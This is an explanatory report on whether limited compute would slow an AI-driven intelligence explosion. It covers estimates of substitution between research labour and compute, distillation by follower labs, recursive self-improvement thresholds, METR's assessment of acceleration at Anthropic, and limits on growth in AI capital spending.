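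With *ρ* = −0.4, the formula is hard to reconcile with this. If compute and labour have equal elasticities today, labour's elasticity in 2012 would have been about 0.02, and doubling the number of researchers would have raised output by less than 2%. If the elasticities were equal in 2012 instead, extra compute would add almost nothing to output now. Neither result fits a field in which new ideas mattered in 2012 and labs compete for chips today.

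The historical argument rules out strong complementarity between research labour and raw compute, but leaves open whether labour complements near-frontier experiments. The number of these experiments a lab can run has changed much less than its raw compute, because the experiments have grown along with the models.

A thought experiment tests the same idea without relying on history. If a lab had OpenAI's chips and as many staff, but everyone thought ten times more slowly and the best researcher was only as good as OpenAI's median employee, it would surely make much slower progress, perhaps ten times slower. It would then be an odd coincidence if the benefits of faster and better thinking stopped at exactly the level of OpenAI's present staff, so a lab whose researchers thought ten times faster should make much faster progress.

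The CES formula is partly consistent with this for a change of that size. With equal weights and *ρ* = −0.4, output falls to about a quarter if staff are ten times slower and rises 2.4-fold if they are ten times faster. The coincidence appears with bigger changes. Research would be about 200 times slower if staff thought a thousand times more slowly, but only 4.9 times faster if they thought a thousand times faster.

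Today's labs may sit near the point where both research labour and compute matter simply because they choose how much of each to buy. A company of slow thinkers would soon find its chips idle and buy fewer, so it would also end up near a balance. The imaginary lab looks unbalanced because it inherited chips that suit a faster staff. By the same reasoning, a lab with very fast AI researchers would want many more chips, and the dispute is over how much it would lose by not getting them.

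Strict complementarity between research labour and compute still looks doubtful when researchers think slowly. It implies that they would gain nothing from more compute, but they could use it to search automatically through thousands of network designs. Evolution produced intelligence by trial and error, without any researchers.

### Estimates from labs' spending

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure *σ* in AI research itself. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and inferred *σ* from how each lab's mix of compute and staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages.

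If a lab produces its research at the lowest possible cost, the CES formula implies:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

*H* is the number of human staff, *w* the average wage, and *r* the rental price of a given amount of compute. *σ* is the slope of the left side plotted against the price term. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, compute per employee stays the same when *σ* is 0, doubles when *σ* is 1, and rises sixfold when *σ* is 2.58.

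Much of the data is approximate. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include staff who do no research. Wages come from company accounts or, where there are none, from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Compute prices are cloud rental rates for the chips each lab was probably using. Research compute is the weakest figure. Whitfill and Wu took training compute from Epoch AI's list of notable models and divided it by three for every lab and year, because The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

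The baseline estimate of *σ* is 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. A second version replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which it takes to be proportional to research compute divided by training compute. This adds training compute to the right side of the equation, and the estimate of *σ* falls to −0.10. A negative *σ* is impossible in the model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for strict complements. The results hold up under most of the checks:

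| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Relative prices predicted from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper describes all these checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but the last one puts the baseline *σ* below 1, on the side of complements. This check treats better software as a further cut in the price of compute, since each operation then achieves more. If compute per employee rises sixfold while the price of compute halves, *σ* is 2.58. If better software has in effect cut the price to about a seventh of its original level, the same sixfold rise gives a *σ* of only 0.9. This is still far from strict complements, because with equal weights the ceiling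 would be above 300.

The statistical uncertainty is also large. With an allowance for errors in the data, a 95% interval around the second estimate extends to about 0.7, the figure from manufacturing. For the data from 2020 onwards, the interval around the baseline estimate includes 1.

### Why the two estimates diverge

The two versions differ on whether research became cheaper. The price of a unit of compute fell steeply while wages did not, and labs responded by using far more compute per employee. They also spent a larger share of their money on compute, as firms do when inputs are substitutes and one gets cheaper.

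Near-frontier experiments, however, became more expensive. If the largest training run grows 4.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, an experiment 1% of that size costs about 3.5 times as much as the year before. Labs kept paying for these experiments even as the cost rose much faster than wages, as firms do when they can't easily do without an input. The choice between the estimates therefore depends on whether research on larger models needs larger experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, lists this as unknown and calls the findings inconclusive.

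A deeper problem is the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute, which by definition makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every lab in every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

The second estimate, −0.10, contains no separate information about experiments. The left side of its equation is the logarithm of training compute, minus the logarithm of staff, minus a constant. The right side also contains the logarithm of training compute, which absorbs the same term on the left. The estimate therefore reflects only the relationship between headcount and relative prices, given the size of the training runs.

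This also weakens one of Whitfill and Wu's arguments for taking the second version seriously. They reason that if the baseline were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not change *σ*. That would be a fair test with real data on research compute. Here, training compute is part of the quantity the equation is meant to explain, so adding it would probably change *σ* even if the baseline were right.

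Later estimates suggest that the ratio is far off. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research, which makes the ratio about 9 to 1 instead of 1 to 3. Some of the gap may come from definitions, since Epoch AI doesn't count a lab's earlier practice runs as final training. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar splits for Chinese companies and for Olmo 3, a family of open models.

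A ratio that is wrong by the same factor every year would change only the constant and leave the baseline slope unaffected, but a ratio that changed over time could affect the slope. If labs devoted a larger share of their compute to experiments as chips became cheaper, research compute per employee grew faster than Whitfill and Wu assumed, and the baseline *σ* should be even higher. The second estimate could move in either direction. The newer estimates cover only a year or so for each company, so they show that the level of the ratio was wrong but not how the ratio changed over time.

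Better evidence would have to come from inside the labs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and compute, possibly with AI systems in place of extra people. Ho and Whitfill also propose randomising compute budgets, as well as testing how well results from small training runs carry over to large ones. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

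That survey could probably detect strict complements, since doubling the researchers alone would then achieve nothing, but it would struggle to distinguish between other values of *σ*. With equal weights, doubling labour raises output by 38% if *σ* is 0.71, by 41% if it is 1, and by 47% if it is 2.58, and managers can't guess that precisely. An experiment would have to change labour by a factor of a hundred to separate these cases clearly, which is only practical with AI labour.

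*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) says only that experiment compute "could be" a strong complement to research labour, and leaves a full account to later work.

### Labs with a tenth of the compute

Several AI companies have talented researchers but much less compute than the frontier labs, which provides a rough natural test of whether talent can replace compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Minimax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

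If labour and compute had equal weights, a lab with an equally good staff but a tenth of the compute would do research at 46% of the frontier's speed if *σ* were 2.58, 32% if it were 1, 24% if it were 0.71, and 10% if the two inputs were strict complements. At any of these speeds, a lab that relied on its own discoveries would fall further behind each year.

Chinese and open-model developers have stayed a fairly constant distance behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a tenth of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for OpenAI's earlier o1. Taken alone, these results seem to show that research talent can make up for a shortage of chips.

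But these labs also learn from frontier labs. They can copy in two ways that let them keep pace without doing equivalent research, and the first is to reproduce a method. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. Knowing that a method works saves a lab many failed attempts, but not all of them. Minimax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

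The other form is distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and Minimax of doing this with its Claude models. It needs surprisingly little data. About 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1, and Minimax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models from Alibaba, the results depended heavily on size:

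| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The savings also depend on the test. Distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score severalfold on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH. The gain over a broad range of tasks is probably smaller, because distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their makers chose and worse elsewhere. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it contributed at most a factor of six.

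Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by several times without closing it. If "several" means three to five, distillation accounts for about half to 70% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Reproduced methods, the followers' own inventions and the remaining lag in capability make up the rest, and no one has measured them separately. The followers' steady lag is therefore much weaker evidence that research labour can replace compute than it appears, because much of the labour and compute behind a follower's model came from the lab it copied.

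Original inventions are better evidence, and they have mostly come from labs with more compute. Google and OpenAI developed the transformer, modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, though DeepSeek has also produced some well-known methods, including a more efficient way for a model to handle long texts. Google and OpenAI also pay more for talent, so compute may not be the whole reason. But a lab short of chips has a strong incentive to try risky ideas that save compute, while a frontier lab may stick to proven methods because a failed run costs it much more.

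If a lab with a tenth of the frontier labs' compute overtook them using its own methods, that would be much stronger evidence that research labour can replace compute. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought this unlikely, but possible if such a lab made a breakthrough as large as reasoning models. It expected the gap in compute to persist or widen over the next two to three years, partly because of export controls on chips.

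## What changes when AI systems do the research

When a lab runs many copies of a model that does research, labour and compute stop being separate inputs:

number of AI researchers = inference compute × software efficiency / compute per copy

If a lab sets aside 10,000 chips for research agents and each copy needs half a chip with today's software, the lab can run 20,000 copies. If better software lets each chip do twice as much, raising software efficiency from 1 to 2, the lab can run 40,000 copies on the same chips. Switching to a smarter model that needs four times as much compute per copy would reduce that to 10,000.

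### Talent that compute can buy

AI labour is cheap for tasks it can do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents used about $18,000 of compute over 800 hours of combined work, or about $22.50 an hour. Anthropic's average employee costs about $1.3 million a year, or roughly $650 an hour.

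The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97%. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

When AI systems do the research, compute becomes more important in one way, because it also supplies the labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the chips used to test ideas. With a fixed human staff, ten times the compute makes progress 2.8 times as fast. If AI systems did all the work, ten times the chips would also supply ten times the labour, and progress would be ten times as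 fast.

But better software can now partly substitute for new chips. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the AI workforce that the same hardware can run, which in this formula speeds up progress by 46%. The larger workforce then finds the next improvement sooner.

So far AI labour uses a small part of labs' hardware. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven work used about 12% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If AI did all the work and Tadepalli's formula held, the best split would give 55% of the compute to the AI systems doing the research. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in the six months to July, so it must have started at 1% or less.

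### The feedback loop

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or training compute. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms faster. Working against the loop, each improvement is harder to find than the last. The loop wins if

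return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. For the loop between capability and research effort to sustain itself, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by 1%. A full point, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, therefore has to raise it by about 15%.

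The estimate of the actual effect starts from a survey in which Anthropic's researchers said AI had made them about four times as productive. In early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown any benefit. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have required productivity to rise more than ninefold.

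The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the researchers overestimated their gains, and the survey covered only people's own output. If labour has an exponent of 0.55, as in Tadepalli's formula, quadrupling the labour raises research effort only 2.1-fold, or about 5% a point. But the effect of each point has been rising, so the most recent points may add more than the average.

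The threshold is just as uncertain. It is based on software efficiency tripling each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. At their later estimate of sixfold growth, the threshold falls to about 9%, roughly equal to the estimated effect. At Ho's best guess of tenfold, it falls to about 7%, and the acceleration would already be sustaining itself. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. The calculation therefore can't establish whether the acceleration is already self-sustaining.

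Spending can be used for a rough check. Cunningham and colleagues infer from earlier work on trading training compute for inference compute that one index point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Multiplying this by AI researchers' share of research spending gives the effect on total research effort. The paper had no data on that share, but Anthropic published an estimate of 12% two days after the paper's date. If that figure is the compute that runs Claude as a researcher, one more point raises research effort by only 2% to 4%. This method assumes that Anthropic already divides its budget in the best way, which is doubtful when the share is changing so quickly.

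The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues combines people, AI researchers and experiment compute into a single quantity, research effort, so the 15% threshold does not depend on whether AI labour can replace experiments. However, the effect of each further percentage point does depend on this. If AI labour and experiments are strong complements and experiment compute stays fixed, each point adds less than the one before, and an acceleration that had started would fade.

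The acceleration could also fade because AI improves some parts of training and not others. If two components each account for half the cost of a training run and AI perfects only one, the cost falls by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, and think an acceleration is more likely in narrow skills, such as optimising code, than in everything AI does.

### More tasks and more workers

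Cunningham and colleagues treat capability as a single number. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also by Tadepalli, separates the share of research tasks that AI can do (capability) from how much work a chip does on those tasks (efficiency). The distinction matters because a million copies of a mediocre researcher may never have the idea that one excellent researcher would have.

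The model treats research tasks as complements, so the tasks AI can't do limit the gains from those it can. Under the paper's central assumption about how easily one task can substitute for another, AI that could do half the tasks would raise research output at most sixfold, even with unlimited compute. If AI could do 90% of them, the maximum would be about 370-fold. Capability alone isn't enough either, because a lab with a fixed number of chips would have to spread the same number of AI workers over more tasks.

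A software intelligence explosion therefore needs both to improve quickly. Each doubling of cumulative research effort has to more than double the AI workforce that a given stock of chips can support. It also has to more than double the ceiling set by the tasks that only people can do. Tadepalli estimates these two returns from recent trends:

| | Return | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
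|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The efficiency return compares how fast software became more efficient (about 2.5-fold each year) with how much research staff grew (2.4-fold). The capability return comes from METR's time horizons. In METR's set of tasks, each doubling of the horizon covers about 60% of the work that was still too long for AI.

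The 49% is the share of 200,000 simulations in which both returns exceeded 1. Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion, because the simulations draw from ranges chosen to span the published estimates. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, which is a firmer result. On these results, the number of workers is more likely to limit AI progress than the range of tasks they can do.

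The model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute they need for experiments. This omission could determine the result. If experiments carry two-thirds of the weight in research and the chips for them stay fixed, the efficiency return falls from 1.07 to about 0.36, far too low for an explosion. More efficient software would recover part of the loss, because small experiments would need less compute.

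### Limits on parallel work

Even a lab with enough chips for every agent and experiment might not be able to use them all at once. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard growth models omit this limit and let research go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work on it.

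AI research is also slowed by experiments that must run in sequence. If a discovery depends on 20 training runs, each designed from the result of the one before, and each run takes five days, the work takes 100 days whether the lab has one cluster or a thousand. More experiment compute lets a lab pursue more lines of research in parallel, but only faster chips or other technical advances shorten each line.

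The workers also have to avoid duplicating each other's work, share what they learn and combine their results. AI agents have some advantages here, because a new copy starts with everything its model knows and can read every log of past experiments. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

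In Trammell's model, either the inputs to research or the tools for dividing and coordinating work among them limit progress, whichever is scarcer. If the tools improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual predictions hold. If they improve more slowly, an explosion takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

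A limit of this kind would weaken both sides of the compute debate, because neither more researchers nor more chips would speed up progress. Restricting the supply of chips would therefore have less effect than the first premise implies. Nobody has measured how close labs are to this limit. Trammell thinks shortages of researchers and equipment have usually mattered more than such a limit in the past, and expects automation to speed up research greatly in any case.

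### How much research AI does

Anthropic has published more about AI's share of its research than any other lab. The first figure below comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and most of the others come from *When AI builds itself*.

| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development work led by Claude | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
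| Merged code written by Claude | a few per cent (before February 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | about 3× (May 2025) | about 52× (April 2026) |
| Research decisions where Claude's next step beat the human's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

To estimate the share of work that Claude led, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into 378 narrow categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). One copy of Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and another rated how far AI had automated it. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but did none of it without people. The rise since February is too large to be rating error alone, but the exact level is less certain because Claude rated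 its own contribution.

The comparison of research decisions also makes Claude look better than it is, because Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and asked whether Claude would have chosen better. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Infobae reported that Anthropic's October securities filing put the figure for the third quarter at over 45 times, but the filing may count code differently. If the two figures are comparable, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, which is stronger evidence that code has become easier to produce than that research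 has sped up.

### Whether progress sped up

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether using AI for research had made the company's models improve faster. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence the staff found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact it, so outsiders can't check the main judgements.

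Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR said it would not be surprised by a true value near 1.3 or 3.

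Labour therefore seems to have grown more than progress sped up. This is what we would expect if compute were the limit, but also under almost any other view of research. If AI made the labour input four times as large, experiment compute stayed the same and the two had equal weights, research would speed up 1.6-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, twofold with an elasticity of 1, and 2.3-fold with Whitfill and Wu's 2.58. METR's range includes all three speed-ups. If labour and compute were strict complements, there would be no speed-up with fixed compute, but experiment compute did not stay the same.

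METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Tadepalli disputes this explanation, pointing to the growth of experiment compute and arguing that a lab has a strong reason to buy more compute for testing ideas when its researchers become more productive. If labour and experiment compute rise by the same factor, the formula attributes 45% of the gain to compute. After allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

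AI could still have started the whole process despite that lower share, since the extra compute may have been worth buying only because AI had produced more ideas to test. The two inputs would then have been complements. Tadepalli concludes that limiting research compute would be an effective way to slow progress.

The timing also weakens the case that AI-led research caused the acceleration. Scores began to rise faster in October 2025, but Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development in February 2026. AI was already helping people by then, and METR thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. The work that Claude led in August may not affect scores until later models come out.

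A compute limit is only one reason why progress might lag behind labour:

- **People may be the limit.** If the 26% of work that Claude led had taken no human time and nothing else had changed, staff would have finished their work only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic says that reviewing code has become a new bottleneck, and that its staff have far more ideas than they can pursue.
- **Labour may have grown less than it seems.** Employees' estimates of their own productivity tend to be too high, and much of the new code is work that nobody would have done before, such as clearing up old bugs.
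- **Improvements may be getting harder to find.** More labour is then necessary just to keep up the old pace.

The total also understates how much research sped up, because capability rises with both training compute and software. If each had accounted for half of the earlier growth, and training compute kept growing at its old rate, software progress would have had to triple for the total to double. Under any of the elasticities above, a fourfold rise in labour with fixed experiment compute would not have tripled software progress, so either experiment compute also grew or labour rose more than fourfold.

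*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. But Anthropic's spending on compute was quadrupling each year at the time, so METR's finding is poor evidence about a lab whose supply of chips has stopped growing.

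### A tenfold cut in compute

A simulation built on the AI Futures Model, a tool for forecasting AI-led research, estimates how much AI researchers depend on compute. It compares two labs with equally capable AI. One keeps all its research and development compute, while the other loses 90% of it, in equal proportion from experiments, AI researchers and final training runs. Neither gets new chips or staff afterwards. In the median case, the lab that lost compute takes about six times as long to reach the next milestone, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

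The smaller lab keeps its best model and can go on training it. In the simulation, capability builds up from all past training, and each operation counts at the efficiency of the software that the lab was using at the time. Right after the cut, capability grows a tenth as fast as before. Growth then recovers as software improves, until capability and software efficiency are growing at the same rate. At that point the slowdown, *N*, is

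N = r^(1/(1 + β)) × 10^(β/(1 + β))

Here *r* is the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, and *β* sets how quickly software improvements get harder to find. With *r* = 4 and *β* = 1, the lab is 6.3 times slower. If improvements get harder very quickly, the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten, because the lab can't make up for its missing training compute with better software. If they barely get harder, the slowdown is close to *r*.

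Even if the cut did not reduce research effort (*r* = 1), the lab would be 3.2 times slower with *β* = 1. It would find new algorithms as easily as before but have only a tenth of the compute to train models that use them. Training compute would therefore limit a lab even if its AI researchers needed no experiments.

The sixfold result can't show that research depends on experiment compute, because that dependence is built into the simulation. While AI does most of the research, the simulation gives experiment compute almost all the weight in research effort. It takes the strength of compute's effect from a poll of AI researchers and holds it constant across the tenfold cut, although no lab has tested a change that large. If AI systems could do much more with small experiments, *r* would be lower and the slowdown milder.

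The simulation also treats all of a lab's training as one continuous run, but real labs sometimes start a new model from scratch. That would take the smaller lab much longer, so a real cut might slow it more than the simulated one. The timing of the cut has a modest effect. A cut two years before AI can fully automate coding slows the lab about fivefold. Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast software is improving today, as in Tadepalli's model.

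### Experiments that could settle the dispute

The labs already have some of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produced. The rate of efficiency progress would be especially useful. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

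Cunningham and colleagues would also like a randomised trial to measure how much researchers benefit from more capable models. A lab could give some teams its newest model and others an older one. At the threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration, a gap of one index point between the models would raise research output by 15%, which few labs have enough teams to detect. A gap of five points would double output, which would be much easier to detect.

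Trammell proposes testing the limits on parallel work by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently. Researchers would measure how far each group gets in a fixed time and find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. They could then test whether better coordination tools raise that size. At the hourly cost of Anthropic's safety experiment, running 1,000 agents around the clock for a week would cost less than $4 million.

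Such a test could also vary the number of chips available for experiments, making it similar to the randomised trial of labour and compute that Cunningham and colleagues suggest. If a hundred times as many agents made little extra progress until they got more chips, experiment compute would be the limit. If more chips made no difference either, the cause would more likely be coordination or the time needed to run experiments one after another.

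A small language model is convenient to study because each training run takes little compute, but for the same reason it is a poor test of whether frontier research needs experiments close to frontier size. To test that, a lab would have to run the same trial on its largest models and give up part of the compute it uses to compete.

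## How much of the economy can pay for compute

A lab can move chips between experiments, training and customers, but it gets more chips only when somebody pays for them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, which is almost 1% of world output, or 3% of US output. The largest cloud companies' capital expenditure has been growing by about 70% a year, while the world economy grows by a few per cent. Spending can't outgrow the economy at that rate for long, but it is unclear when it will slow and how fast compute will grow afterwards.

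### Spending in 2026

A handful of American companies supply much of the money. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives their combined spending, along with analysts' average forecasts:

| Year | Capital expenditure | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
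| 2026 (partly forecast) | $777 billion | +87% |
| 2027 (forecast) | $1.1 trillion | +42% |
| 2028 (forecast) | $1.2 trillion | +9% |
| 2029 (forecast) | $1.1 trillion | −8% |
| 2030 (forecast) | $1.2 trillion | +9% |

The latest company results show no slowdown in spending yet. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Their combined plans for the year rose from about $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion by October. Microsoft had just cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027.

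Not all of the five largest companies' $777 billion is spent on AI. Amazon's total, for example, includes its shops and warehouses. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) attributes roughly 75% of the five companies' spending to AI, which would be about $580 billion. Epoch AI's figure of nearly $1 trillion must therefore include a lot of spending by other companies, or be based on a broader definition of AI spending.

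Analysts expect AI capital expenditure to level off in 2027 at about 1% of world output. Their forecasts are a poor guide to 2029, because they have been far too low even for the current year. The Next Web (2026) reports, from figures compiled by Reuters, that the average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

### The labs' share of the world's compute

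Frontier labs' compute has grown faster than the world total partly because they started with a small share of it. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which 12 to 16 million were probably in operation, depending on how long installation takes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million and Anthropic at least 1 million, a combined share of 15–20%. Including xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta, the share was probably still under half.

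The rest of the chips are used to recommend videos and advertisements, run other developers' language models, and serve fields such as biology and robotics. The estimates for individual labs are tentative, especially for Google and Meta, which don't disclose how they divide their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* gives a range of 1 million to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind.

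Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year, while the world's capacity triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, from 20% to 27%, 36%, 47%, 63% and, after five years, 84%. In the sixth year they would need more compute than the world has. If the world's compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would reach that limit during the fourth year.

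The labs would struggle to get more compute well before they reached 100%. Other companies hold much of the remaining capacity under long contracts, and Meta is unlikely to switch off the systems that sell its advertising. A lab can outbid some of them, as Anthropic did when it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. But that raises the price of compute for everyone. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026.

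Once the labs have absorbed most of the spare capacity, either their compute growth falls to the world's rate or the world has to build compute faster. If a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, spending has to grow by a factor of 4 / 1.3, or about 3.1, every year for the world's compute to keep quadrupling annually. Spending would rise from 1% of world output in 2027 to 3% in 2028, 9% in 2029 and 29% in 2030. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates the economy. This part of the argument is much firmer than the estimates of each lab's share, because an error in the 1% starting figure moves the date by only a year or two.

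### A ceiling on spending

Even the present 70% growth in spending would soon become implausible. If world output grows by 5% a year in money terms, the share that goes to AI compute rises by a factor of 1.7 / 1.05, or 1.62, each year:

| Years from now | Share of world output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 4.2% |
| 4 | 6.9% |
| 5 | 11% |

AI spending would pass 10% of world output in just under five years. The world currently invests about a quarter of its output in everything, including houses, roads, factories and power stations, so AI would then account for more than a third of all investment.

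Nobody knows the maximum share of world output that could go to compute, but the exact limit makes little difference to when spending would reach it. If spending grows 70% a year, it would reach 3% of world output in a little over two years, 10% in just under five and 20% in a little over six. Doubling the limit would delay the date by about 17 months.

After that, spending could grow only as fast as the economy. With compute per dollar growing by a factor of 1.3 a year and spending by 1.05, new compute would grow by a factor of 1.37 a year, compared with 2.2 when spending grew by a factor of 1.7. Its doubling time would lengthen from about 10 months to 27, and most of the remaining growth would come from better chips.

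Growth in installed compute would slow more gradually. If installed compute had been growing 2.2-fold a year, it would grow about 1.7-fold in the first year at the ceiling, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. Epoch AI therefore expects no sudden halt in AI progress. Labs could keep training new models, and even flat spending would increase installed compute for years.

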